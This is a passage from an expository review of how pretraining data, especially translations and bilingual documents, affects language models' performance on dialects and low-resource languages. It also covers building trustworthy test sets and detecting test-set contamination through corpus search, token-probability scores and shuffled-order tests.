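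Briakou and colleagues tested this by training small versions of PaLM, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on four data sets. The first kept PaLM's mixture, the second left out instances with translations, the third also left out all other bilingual instances, and the fourth left out everything identified as non-English. They replaced what they removed with other text to keep the total the same. For translation into English from French, German, Italian and Spanish, without examples in the prompt, the smaller model's average fell from 12.5 BLEU to 5.1 when they removed the translations, which were only 0.5% of the data. It fell to 3.9 when they also removed the other bilingual text, and to 1.1 when they removed the remaining non-English text.

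The larger model's score fell much less. It was 24.0 with all the training text and 22.2 without translations, and removing the other bilingual text as well did not lower it further (22.4). With five examples in the prompt, removing translations lowered the score by 5.9 points at 1 billion parameters and 3.0 at 8 billion. The larger model was probably undertrained, since it was trained on no more text than the smaller one, so the comparison shows only roughly how the effect changes with size. No comparable experiment exists for the strongest models of 2026.

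When trained without any text identified as non-English, the larger model still scored 17.3 BLEU from the four European languages, though it could translate only from languages in Latin script. Briakou and colleagues suggested that larger models may make better use of the little non-English text that the filters missed, or of similarities between languages that share a script. Removing the identified text didn't resolve this ambiguity, which an evaluator of a dialect also faces.

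### The same sentences, together or apart

If translations matter, it should also matter whether a sentence and its translation appear side by side. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested this with models of 1.1 billion parameters, adding text from translated sentence pairs in Indonesian and Chinese to a mostly English corpus. They also checked that no test sentences were in the training data, so leakage cannot explain the results.

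With no added text, the model scored 1.5 BLEU from Indonesian into English. Adding only the Indonesian halves of the pairs raised this to 5.9. Adding both halves, but following each Indonesian sentence with a random English one, gave 14.7. Putting the same sentences next to their own translations gave 27.5. From Chinese into English, the increase was smaller, from 4.5 to 7.4. Translation from English into Indonesian depended almost entirely on the pairing, scoring 2.0 with random pairs and 22.0 with correct ones. Qorib and colleagues could run each set-up only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

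The order of training also mattered. When the translations came at the start, the model learned to translate but lost the ability completely as training continued on other text. A model given only English-to-Indonesian pairs at the end scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 in reverse. A token count for a dialect doesn't measure any of this, so two corpora with the same amount of Bhojpuri could produce very different translation scores, depending on how much of it is paired with translations and when it appears in training.

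They also looked at bilingual text that was in the corpus by accident. For each foreign word in some translation test sentences, they checked whether it ever occurred within 2,048 tokens of its English translation. Among words of similar frequency, the model trained without added translations more often correctly translated the words that had occurred near their translations. This is again a correlation, and names or technical terms may be easy to translate and also appear near their translations. The model also scored below 2 BLEU when translating from either language, so there were few correct translations to compare.

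### Translation collapses, comprehension barely moves

A training corpus can contain translations by accident. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), which follows a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training on nine languages, reports small amounts of them even though nobody added any on purpose. To study a model trained without translations, researchers have to search the corpus for them and delete them.

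Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this for English paired with German, Spanish and French. For each pair they took 60 billion tokens per language from FineWeb2 and its English counterpart. They labelled every sentence with fastText and computed *P*, the share of the document in each language, weighted by sentence length. They then calculated the document's entropy:

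*H* = −∑ *P* log *P*

*H* is zero when the whole document is in one language, and highest when the two languages have equal shares. A large language model checked the documents with *H* above 0.1. With natural logarithms, a document reaches that threshold when about 2% of it is in the second language. The checks confirmed that about 2% of the corpus was bilingual. Of these bilingual documents, 14% contained translations, such as theses with abstracts in two languages. Another 72% contained code-switching, which here means any related text in two languages that is not a translation. The remaining 14% mixed the languages by accident, as when an English article contains a French software notice.

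For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained four models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch: one on all the documents, one without the bilingual documents, one with only the translations put back, and one with only the code-switching put back. The table shows some of the results for these 12 models. XQuAD and MLQA are reading tests in which the question and the passage are in different languages. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

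| Test | All documents | No bilingual documents | Translations put back | Code-switching put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, average BLEU | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| XQuAD, exact answers (%) | 30.4 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 29.5 |
| MLQA, exact answers (%) | 21.7 | 23.2 | 22.1 | 19.7 |
| Inference in German (%) | 44.5 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 41.4 |
| HellaSwag in German (%) | 34.8 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

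Translation scores fell by more than half, then mostly recovered when the translations were restored. The scores for the six separate directions average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8 in the last three columns, about a point above the published averages, but the pattern is the same. Code-switching text did not help with German, but it raised the score for Spanish into English from 8.3 to 16.0, recovering more than half of what that direction had lost. The abstract's claim that code-switching "contributes minimally" is therefore too strong for Spanish.

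In a sample of 1,000 attempts to translate English into German, the model without bilingual documents produced German only 44% of the time, against 87% for the model with them. Most of the other outputs were still in English. Even when it did produce German, it scored 7.7 BLEU against 17.4, often keeping the gist but losing details such as "immediately". Poor prompting can also cause output in the wrong language. PaLM wrote in the right language 69% of the time with a standard prompt and 97% when the prompt gave each language's name in that language, as in "Français:". But Shao and colleagues gave their models five examples, and five examples had been enough to bring PaLM to almost 100%.

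To see why comprehension held up, they checked how often the vector for a sentence inside the models was closest to the vector for its translation. In the middle layers, this happened 93.7% of the time with bilingual documents and 92.5% without them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1% without bilingual documents. A model can apparently match the meanings of whole sentences after training on each language separately, but it needs translations to match individual words precisely.

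The stable comprehension scores are less informative than they look, partly because some of the tests were too hard for models of this size to show a loss. German scores on ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, were between 23% and 25%, and most scores on a two-way paraphrase test were close to 50%. Guessing would give about the same results. Scores on HellaSwag and inference were above chance and also stayed stable, so the finding doesn't rest on the uninformative tests alone. More importantly, every model was trained on 60 billion tokens of ordinary German, Spanish or French, so it could answer a German question from what it had learned in German, without transferring anything from English.

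Removing the language itself gives a different result in the reasoning tests of Qorib and colleagues. Some of their models received Indonesian only as stray text in the original corpus, and then trained on Chinese-English translations. These models scored 50.0% on the Indonesian common-sense tests, which is chance for two-way choices, while models trained on Indonesian-English translations scored 55% to 56%. In Chinese, models without added Chinese scored 45% to 46%, also chance for that mix of tests, and models with it scored about 50.5%. The stray text was 0.19% of the corpus for Indonesian and 0.12% for Chinese. If those shares hold for tokens, that is roughly 300 million and 200 million tokens, which was not enough for a model of this size to score above chance.

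The kind of text to look for depends on the test. When a model translates well from a dialect, the evaluator should search the corpus for pages that pair the dialect with a translation, such as dictionaries, song lyrics and religious texts. For reading comprehension or inference, ordinary dialect text matters more, so the absence of translations from the corpus is no evidence that the score is zero-shot.

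### How far this carries to dialects

Much more text is available in German, Spanish and French than in a dialect. A model with 60 billion tokens of German has plenty of material to learn the language from German text alone. If it has only a few million tokens of a dialect, the mixed documents may be a large part of them. Shao and colleagues leave low-resource languages as an open question.

Dialects also share most of their words with a language the model handles well. A model trained on many Hindi-English translations might use them to translate Bhojpuri, because many Bhojpuri words resemble Hindi ones. In that case, removing the Hindi-English translations would lower the Bhojpuri score even if the corpus contained no Bhojpuri. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Such a drop would mean that translation from a dialect depends on translations from the standard language, and that searching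 only for dialect text would miss an important cause of the score.

Experiments with mixed text suggest that closeness between languages matters. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that training on text that switches between languages generally improved language proficiency, task scores and alignment between the two languages for English and Dutch, but not for English and Chinese. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), where English and Arabic had no vocabulary in common, swapping words between the two languages in up to 60% of documents did not lead models to share knowledge between them. A dialect and its standard language are very close, so code-switching between them might help more than it did in German. However, both experiments used artificial switching, and real dialect writers switch less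 randomly.

The removal method would also fail on dialects, because its entropy filter assumes that a classifier can tell the two languages apart. Suppose the classifier gives every sentence of a purely Bhojpuri document a score of 0.7 for Bhojpuri and 0.3 for Hindi. The document's entropy is then 0.61, six times the threshold, and the filter flags it as bilingual. Shao and colleagues had a large language model check the flagged documents, but that model would have to recognise Bhojpuri reliably. Otherwise the experiment would delete ordinary dialect text along with the mixed documents, and it would be impossible to separate the effects of removing each.

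### Training without the related language

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same corpus, but with the dialect text removed for one of them. The score of the model trained without dialect text would measure transfer, and the difference between the two scores would measure the effect of exposure. In the invented example from the beginning, a model scored 62% on dialect questions for which guessing yields 25%. If a second model trained without the dialect scored 58%, 33 of the first model's 37 points above chance would not depend on dialect text. If the second model scored 35%, that would be true of only 10 points.

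The closest published experiment concerns Faroese. In *mmBERT*, Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) built a multilingual model of 307 million parameters that labels and searches text but does not generate it. They trained it on almost 3 trillion tokens, first in 60 languages and then in 110. They then continued training separate versions on a final 100 billion tokens each, one with the same 110 languages and another with all 1,833 languages in FineWeb2. Only the larger set included Faroese, a close relative of Icelandic, and Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. They tuned the versions to answer questions in English and tested them in Faroese and Tigrinya.

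The score was F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The version with more languages scored 15.4 points higher in Faroese, a gain of 26%, and 12.1 points higher in Tigrinya, a gain of 68%. These figures imply that the score rose from about 59 to about 75 in Faroese, and from about 18 to about 30 in Tigrinya. The version without deliberate training on Faroese therefore reached roughly four fifths of the other version's Faroese score, compared with three fifths in Tigrinya.

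This is encouraging for transfer between closely related languages, but it does not measure transfer from Icelandic. Marone and colleagues were testing whether adding languages late in training worked, so they had no reason to remove Faroese from the earlier text, and some may have been there under an Icelandic or Danish label. The larger set also added over 1,700 other languages, so the gain may not come from Faroese text alone. And a model can find some answers by matching names and numbers, with little knowledge of the language, so an F1 score of 59 does not mean 59% comprehension.

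Other recent experiments provide part of what this test would need. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compares models tuned on the tested language with models tuned on up to nine others, but the underlying models had already been pretrained on large multilingual corpora. *Family Matters* (2025) reports that Faroese models did better on most benchmarks when they had first learned a Scandinavian language rather than only English. All of these models were then trained on Faroese, so the comparison shows the value of a related language as a starting point but gives no score for a model trained without Faroese. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), English and Russian were about equally useful as sources of transfer to a set of languages that included relatives of Russian, as long as neither made up more than half of the data. One explanation the paper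 offers is that the smaller languages still had enough text of their own. If so, training on a language's own text can hide the advantage of having a close relative in the corpus.

Researchers can also remove particular facts from the training data while keeping other text in the language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) starts with a 572-million-parameter model trained only on English, then continues training on versions of a Persian corpus with different amounts of factual content removed. It scores Persian answers separately for facts the model gets right in English and facts it gets wrong. If the model can state a fact in Persian that is missing from the Persian text, the knowledge probably came from English. This method would suit dialects well, because a list of facts is easier to search for than a whole dialect. Persian is only distantly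 related to English, though, and the method tests knowledge transfer, not comprehension of the dialect.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares the internal states of models that were each trained on a single language, using translations of the same sentences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.78, against 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched. It was higher for English and German (0.82) than for Chinese and Arabic (0.64), and grammatical distance was the best predictor of the differences. The researchers also used translated sentences to compute a rotation that maps one model's states onto another's. When they inserted a rotated state from the English model into the German one, the German model's answer about a country's capital usually changed to the English model's answer. Related languages lead models to similar internal structures without shared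 training, which makes transfer between them plausible. But the study did not test any model on a language absent from its training data. The German model was trained on German, and the rotation relied on translations.

Adding dialect text to a model's training is easier than removing it. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) describes a design for Québec French that compares each model with itself before the extra training, averages over three random seeds and varies the share of informal text. An evaluator can use this approach on any open model. It shows whether more dialect text would help, but the model may already have been trained on plenty of Québec French, so its starting score can't be treated as the score of a model that had seen none.

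A full removal experiment on a dialect would take a lot of computing time but would be feasible at a small scale. Each model of Shao and colleagues took about 6,100 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so two corpora with three runs each would take about 37,000 hours. Branching from a shared model near the end of training, as Marone and colleagues did, would take far less time because only about the last thirtieth of the training has to be repeated. It would work only if the training before the branch included no dialect text. Either way, the result would apply to small models. Even *ATLAS* (2025), a study of transfer between languages with 774 training runs, stops at 8 billion parameters, and PaLM's results suggest that the effect of removing text can change considerably between 1 and 8 billion.

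## Finding or building a test set for a language variety that has few

Counting the dialect text in a corpus, or retraining a model without that text, is of little use unless there is a good test in the dialect. Most related languages have at most one or two tests, usually translations from English that have been on the web for years. An evaluator has to either use a flawed public test or build a new one.

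### What already exists

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. Of these languages, 48 (22%) appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a surprising score against a second test. The October 2026 version of the paper gives this share as 36% or 37%, which does not fit its own count of 48. The higher figure is the share of languages that appear in only one benchmark, which can contain several datasets. The April draft listed 48 languages in only one dataset and 82 (37%) in only one benchmark.

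The tests also cover few skills. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 task types, while the 160 languages with few resources typically have tests for one to three. Uppadhyay and colleagues count each dataset in each language as one entry, and for the languages with the least digital text, 29% of entries test translation and another 25% test sentiment or other classification. An evaluator may have a test of whether a model can label a sentence in such a language, but none of whether it can follow instructions in it.

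Translations from English make up 56% of all entries but only 35% of datasets, because a translated dataset usually covers many languages, while a dataset of questions written by speakers covers only a few. Text by native speakers makes up about 20% of entries for the least-resourced languages and about 40% for the largest.

The audit barely covers dialects. Its list of benchmarks includes INDIC-DIALECT but not DialectBench, a 2024 collection of existing dialect datasets. Srivastava and Chiang relied on DialectBench for much of their 2026 study, but the supply of test data is so uneven that recognising names was the only task they could run in all three of German, Italian and Arabic dialects. For Arabic sentiment, DialectBench combines datasets with different labelling schemes, so Srivastava and Chiang reduced every label to positive or negative and dropped the neutral sentences. A model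 may score lower on one dialect than on another because the annotators worked differently.

### What each kind of test costs

The easiest option is a parallel test set that already includes the variety. The part of FLORES-200 that researchers normally use for testing has 1,012 sentences per language, and Belebele and SIB-200 reuse FLORES-200 text. Since the items are the same in every language, the evaluator can directly measure how much a model's performance drops from another language to the variety. But good results on all three tests are weaker evidence than good results on three unrelated tests, because one bad translation or leaked passage can affect all of them.

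Other tests vary greatly in size. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) brings together 22 datasets for African languages. NTREX has 2,000 translated sentences per language, AfriXNLI (derived from XNLI) has 600 inference items, and NaijaRC has only 80 to 190 reading questions.

If no test includes the variety, the evaluator can ask speakers to translate an existing one. Vico and Libovický (2026), in *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography*, did this for a Romance language of north-western Italy that FLORES+ does not include. Volunteers recruited through social media and word of mouth translated Italian FLORES+ sentences. The 200 questionnaires took about seven minutes each and yielded 145 usable translations, 75 of which had a SIB-200 topic label. This method is cheap, but the new test keeps the subject matter of the old one, and a model may already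 have been trained on the original.

Text that speakers compose in the dialect avoids both problems, but it has no counterpart in the standard language, so the evaluator can't calculate how much a model's performance drops in the dialect. Translating the finished items into the standard language can solve this, and it leaves the dialect wording untouched. Collecting existing dialect text from the web is easier but riskier, because model developers can collect the same text. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most benchmark content comes from publicly accessible sources, such as news (17%) and social media (13.3%).

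A dictionary can supply thousands of test items with little work, but they test words out of context. New recordings suit dialects that people speak more than they write, but they require speakers, equipment and a model that can process speech.

### When translation makes transfer look easy

A translator who works from the standard language may keep its word order and choose a shared word where a speaker would naturally use a distinctive one. The measured drop in performance will then be smaller than the real one, as with the Najdi version of FLORES-200, which is very close to Standard Arabic.

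An evaluator can check for this by scoring the standard text as if it were a translation into the dialect. Vico and Libovický compared the original Italian sentences with the Piedmontese references using chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. The Italian was closer to the references than the models' Piedmontese was. They suggest that the similarity between Italian and Piedmontese may explain why the models understood Piedmontese.

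Some of the closeness exists because the languages are related. But the volunteers had the Italian sentence in front of them, and most mainly used Italian in daily life, so translation may have increased it. An evaluator could estimate by how much by comparing the share of distinctive words in the test with the share in spontaneous writing. This is possible on a small scale for Piedmontese, because an existing corpus of social media posts includes 288 Piedmontese examples.

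Recordings can have the same weakness. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) used a corpus in which speakers of 20 dialects read standard Japanese sentences and said them in their own dialect. When models translated transcripts of these recordings into English, the BLEU score was 73% to 86% of the score for the standard sentences.

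The English references may bias this comparison against the dialects. GPT-4o produced them from the standard sentences, so if a speaker changed a nuance, a correct translation of the dialect could lose points. The ratio was lower for speech, at 64% to 78%, but Mizumoto and colleagues had no recordings of the standard sentences and used a synthetic voice for them. The speech result therefore mixes the effect of dialect with the difference between human and synthetic voices.

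### Correct answers in the wrong spelling

When a dialect has no settled spelling, a model's writing in it can look worse than it is. For "It is the biggest acquisition in eBay's history", a Piedmontese volunteer wrote *A l'è la pi granda aquisission ënt la stòria d'ebay*. Google's open model Gemma 3 wrote *A l'é la pì gròssa acquisission an la stòria d'eBay*. Vico and Libovický consider the model's version understandable, but only four of its ten words match the reference exactly, and never more than two in a row. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, would score it close to zero.

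No agreed standard exists to settle such cases. Only 11% of the volunteers believed that people follow a standard when they write Piedmontese. COMET might treat two spellings as equivalent, but it would need Piedmontese training data, which does not exist. If testing translation out of the dialect is not enough, the evaluator can collect several references from different writers or ask speakers to rate the output.

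### When the label is wrong

A wrong language label can affect every item in a test. A model that reads Occitan well could appear to fail on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because most of the translations labelled Occitan were in Francoprovençal.

If the text is really in the standard language, the error makes the model look better. The invented model scored 70% in the standard language and 62% in dialect, where guessing yields 25%. Suppose an evaluator tests it on nine dialects, but three of the tests are practically in the standard language. The model scores 62% on six tests and 70% on the other three, an average of 64.7%. The measured drop, as a share of the standard-language score above guessing, shrinks from 18% to 12%, which understates the loss by a third. Asking a speaker of each dialect to read some of the sentences should reveal an error this large.

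### Errors in FLORES-200

Every language in FLORES-200 had to pass a quality check. For its predecessor, FLORES-101, reviewers checked a 20% sample of the translations and required a score of at least 90 out of 100, according to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024). FLORES-200 kept this threshold, though *No Language Left Behind* acknowledges that spelling was increasingly inconsistent in less standardised languages.

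Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, asked one native speaker of each of four languages to recheck the first 50 sentences of the development set. They scored quality in two ways. The first gives each sentence three points if it is correct, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical error. The second adds up the errors, weighted by severity, and divides the total by the number of words.

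| Language | Correct sentences out of 50 | Critical errors | Quality by sentence | Quality by word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% | 83% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% | 94% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% | 86% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% | 71% |

Neither measure is strictly comparable with the original threshold, because the FLORES-101 paper does not explain how its score was calculated. The figures are also uncertain because they are based on one speaker and 50 sentences per language. Even so, they show serious problems in the translations into Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar. The speaker found missing information in 20 of the 50 sentences and mistranslations in 22.

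The case of South Azerbaijani is less clear. The speaker marked spelling errors in 29 sentences and reported that the text often lacked an invisible character that keeps certain letters from joining. Because spelling varies among writers of the language, another speaker might have accepted some of these sentences.

Missing information also affects SIB-200 and Belebele. If the translator left out the words that a topic label or an answer depends on, even a fluent reader would have to guess, and an evaluator could mistake a model's low score for failed transfer.

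The choice of source text causes further problems. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted word for a "pit stop" in motorsport or for spring as a season. Translation systems that Taguchi and colleagues trained on natural Jinghpaw text did poorly on FLORES+ but much better on a separate test the researchers had made.

### A dictionary of the Mainz dialect

*Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* turns a printed dictionary from 1966 into a test. The researchers photographed the pages, converted them to text and spent about four hours correcting the result by hand. A script then extracted the dialect word from each entry, and a language model extracted the definition. This yielded 2,351 usable entries, and the researchers reserved 1,851 of them for testing. In a sample of 100 entries, 6% had a wrong definition and 12% contained unnecessary material.

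Besides defining dialect words, the models had to supply the dialect word for a given definition. They averaged 0.56% accuracy on this second task, and the best model reached 1.51%, or 28 of 1,851 words. An answer counted only if its spelling matched the dictionary exactly. Since even the name of the dialect has two spellings, *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*, the test probably rejected some correct answers. The same models averaged 58.77% on the equivalent task in English, so spelling is unlikely to account for most of the failure.

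In the definition task, where the best model scored 6.27%, Llama 3.3 judged whether each answer matched the dictionary. The researchers checked 50 answers it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. It had wrongly accepted four and wrongly rejected none, so they regarded the reported accuracy as close to an upper limit. But even if about 6% of all its rejections were wrong, a sample of 50 could contain none of them. Llama 3.3 rejected almost 94% of the best model's answers, so that model's true accuracy could be as high as about 11%, which is still very low.

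A dialect dictionary also tends to favour words that the standard lacks, such as *Schimmes* (hunger), and to leave out the shared vocabulary that makes transfer possible. Its bias is the opposite of a translated test's, and 6% accuracy on its words does not mean that a model understands 6% of Mainz speech. Some words follow regular patterns, and the best model's accuracy rose to 9.24% when the prompt included the 50 training entries spelled most like the test word. Testing present-day speakers would also be useful, because the dialect has been losing words and some entries may now be obscure.

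### Recordings of unpublished West Frisian

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could correct a speech recogniser's mistakes in West Frisian, which about 400,000 people speak in the north of the Netherlands. The public test, Common Voice, takes much of its text from Wikipedia, so a model might simply recall the sentences.

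To rule this out, Hao and colleagues took 103 sentences from a storybook after checking that no electronic version was online, and a native speaker wrote 100 new ones. Four speakers read them aloud in a laboratory, producing 811 recordings. The table shows the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct text.

| System | Common Voice | Unpublished text |
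|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| Recogniser with a simple Frisian language model | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Best of the recogniser's five suggestions | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.1 correcting the suggestions, best setting | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 reduced the error rate by 34% on Common Voice and 35% on the unpublished text. If it had relied on recalling published sentences, the reduction should have been smaller on the unpublished text. It also did better than the best of the recogniser's five suggestions, so it must have supplied correct words that the best suggestion lacked.

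The comparison is not exact, because the two sets differ in more than whether they had been published. The researchers had tuned the recogniser on Common Voice, so it made more mistakes on the new text and left more for GPT-5.1 to correct. The new set also has only 203 different sentences and four speakers, all men, compared with 904 speakers in the Common Voice test. The similar reductions make a large effect of leakage unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

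A storybook that is not online could still be in a private collection of scanned books, so the newly written sentences are the safer half. Separate results for the two halves would show whether this matters. Neither half rules out that GPT-5.1 was trained on plenty of other Frisian text, so the result shows real ability in Frisian but does not show that the ability came from Dutch or English.

### Native questions with a withheld half

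Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) commissioned 500 questions in each of 31 languages for *MultiLoKo*. They sampled passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language and removed topics known worldwide. Native speakers wrote difficult questions, each with one short answer, and reviewers from another company checked them. Two more people then answered each question, and Hupkes and Bogoychev discarded it if either disputed the original answer or found the question ambiguous. They published 250 questions per language and withheld the other 250. Developers have to submit their model to an outside provider to get a score on the withheld half.

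They also had the English questions translated into the other 30 languages, which allowed a direct comparison of native and translated tests. GPT-4o's scores on the two differed by up to 22 points in individual languages, more than chance would explain with 250 questions each. The models ranked in the same order on both. A translated test may be good enough for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to how well one model handles a particular language, which is what a transfer study has to measure.

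The withheld questions come from less visited pages than the published ones, and the models averaged 21% on them and 24% on the published half. This split tests rarer knowledge but makes leakage harder to detect, since the difference may reflect the published half's more familiar topics. If Hupkes and Bogoychev had divided the questions at random, a clearly higher score on the published half would have suggested leakage.

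This method would also need a different source for many dialects, because MultiLoKo requires a Wikipedia with thousands of pages on local subjects. Even where a smaller Wikipedia exists, it may not reflect how people write. Vico and Libovický note that Piedmontese Wikipedia largely follows a standard spelling, unlike everyday writing.

### Keeping a new test out of training data

Keeping the questions private protects well against contamination, but someone has to run the scoring service for years. Testing a closed model through its developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer, who could store them. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite proposals to demand that these developers let evaluators exclude test data from training.

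They also mention publishing the test as an encrypted file together with its password, so that people can open it but an ordinary web crawler collects only unreadable data. This prevents accidental leakage but not deliberate use, and it stops working once somebody posts a decrypted copy.

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file of the test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on one of the files. But this filtering works only if developers do the search, and it misses copies and translations of the questions that leave out the string.

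Another option is to write the test, or collect its text, after the model's training cutoff. This requires no secrecy, but the protection lasts only until developers train the next model on newer data. Uppadhyay and colleagues found stronger signs of leakage in older, well-known tests than in recent ones, so a new test has some advantage even without other protection.

Copyright law limits access to the Mainz dictionary dataset. The researchers created it under a German exception for text mining, which lets them share it with a defined group for research, so they provide it only on request. This keeps the file away from crawlers, though anyone can still scan the printed dictionary.

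The main objection to hiding a test is that speakers of the language can't inspect it. Taguchi and colleagues could find the errors in the Jinghpaw sentences because FLORES+ is public. If the sentences had been secret, developers would have seen only low scores and might have blamed their models. Documentation seldom makes up for this, as only 8 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited describe their annotators' backgrounds.

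Publishing half of the questions, as Hupkes and Bogoychev did, partly answers the objection. Tagalog was the second-easiest language in MultiLoKo, and they suspect that its questions are less complex. A Tagalog speaker can check this in the published half but not in the withheld one. The English translations show outsiders what the questions are about, but they can't reveal unnatural wording in the original.

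Splitting a dialect test set at random into a published half and a hidden half would make the published half a fair sample of the hidden one. Speakers of the dialect from outside the project could read the hidden half under a confidentiality agreement and publish the number and kinds of errors they find. Once new questions have replaced the hidden ones, the evaluator can release the old ones for everyone to examine.

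## Testing whether a model has already seen the test set

An evaluator who relies on a public test needs to check it for leakage. The available methods depend on whether the evaluator can see the training corpus, the probabilities the model assigns to text, or only the model's answers. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only three of 23 recent model releases reported any such check, and all three used techniques designed for English.

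### Searching the training data

If the corpus is open, the evaluator can search it for the test items. An item usually counts as leaked if enough of its n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words, tokens or characters) occur in the corpus. A small *n* produces false matches on common phrases, while with a large *n* the search can miss a copy that has a different quotation mark or line break. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for three 50-character pieces of each item. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) note in *Data Contamination Quiz* that this rule produces many false positives and false negatives. The rule is also stricter in some languages than in others, because 50 characters are about eight words in English but can be a long sentence in Chinese.

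Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested how passage length affects exact search in a public index that counts how often a sequence occurs in certain open corpora. For most of twelve passages from novels, the count stayed the same as the passage grew to 40 words. For a minority, it fell by about 90% somewhere beyond 25 words, where the copies differed in formatting. Whole paragraphs of 140 words usually had no matches. Nik Khah therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words. An evaluator could search for a stretch of that length from each test item.

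A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. To catch this, Nik Khah began every batch with a sentence known to be in the corpus. For a dialect, the known sentence should be in that dialect, because an English one would not reveal a problem with special characters. The index may also be incomplete. For example, the one for the OLMo-2 models omits the data from their final training stage.

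A match does not always mean that the test leaked. The English sentences of FLORES come from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021, *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*), so a corpus can contain them without containing the test. Translators wrote the versions in other languages for the test, which makes a match with the Bhojpuri text much stronger evidence of a leak. Exact search also misses items that leaked in translation, a problem that *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines in Arabic.

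Most evaluators cannot search a model's training data for the test set. In October 2024, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard and found that none had disclosed its training data (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, 2024).

### Scores from token probabilities

Evaluators can obtain the probability of each token in a text from open models and some closed ones. Training raises the probability of the training text, so a leaked item should have a higher probability than a comparable new one. Membership tests score each item on this basis. The simplest score is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. Min-K% averages the logarithms of only the lowest K% of token probabilities (the lowest fifth if K is 20) and labels the item as seen if the average is above a threshold. This method relies on the assumption that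 unseen text contains more very improbable tokens.

Researchers usually evaluate membership scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text that included four English benchmarks once each. Every membership score they tried, including Min-K%, had an AUC of about 0.5.

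Repeating a sentence in the training data does surprisingly little to make it easier to detect. Nik Khah tested how well the loss of another 1-billion-parameter model separated unseen sentences from sentences with known numbers of copies in its corpus. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. A poorly matched set of unseen sentences can also make a weak detector look good. When Nik Khah compared the same famous lines with unseen sentences in a different style, the AUC rose to 0.94, although the model's memory of the lines had not changed.

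Dialects make matching harder. Swiss German spellings break into improbable tokens, so a threshold chosen on standard German could label leaked Swiss German items as unseen. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a score that corrects for how common each token is, using frequencies estimated separately for each language. Even then, a test that is accurate in one language may not be as accurate in another. In *The Model's Language Matters* (2025), which used small models tuned for classification, membership tests succeeded more often in English and Italian than in French.

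### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Evidence of contamination that is too weak to identify one leaked item can still add up over a whole test. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) look for this evidence in the order of the items. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file may assign the original order a higher probability because it has learned which item follows which.

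The evaluator joins the items into one text, calculates its log-probability, and repeats this for *m* random orders. The p-value is then

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher log-probability than the published order) / (*m* + 1)

If 3 of 99 shuffled orders score higher than the published order, *p* is 0.04. A model that had not seen the file would give a value that low only 4% of the time. With 99 shuffles *p* cannot fall below 0.01, so stronger evidence requires more shuffles and much more computing. Oren and colleagues therefore also offer a faster version. It divides the file into blocks of consecutive items and, for each block, subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

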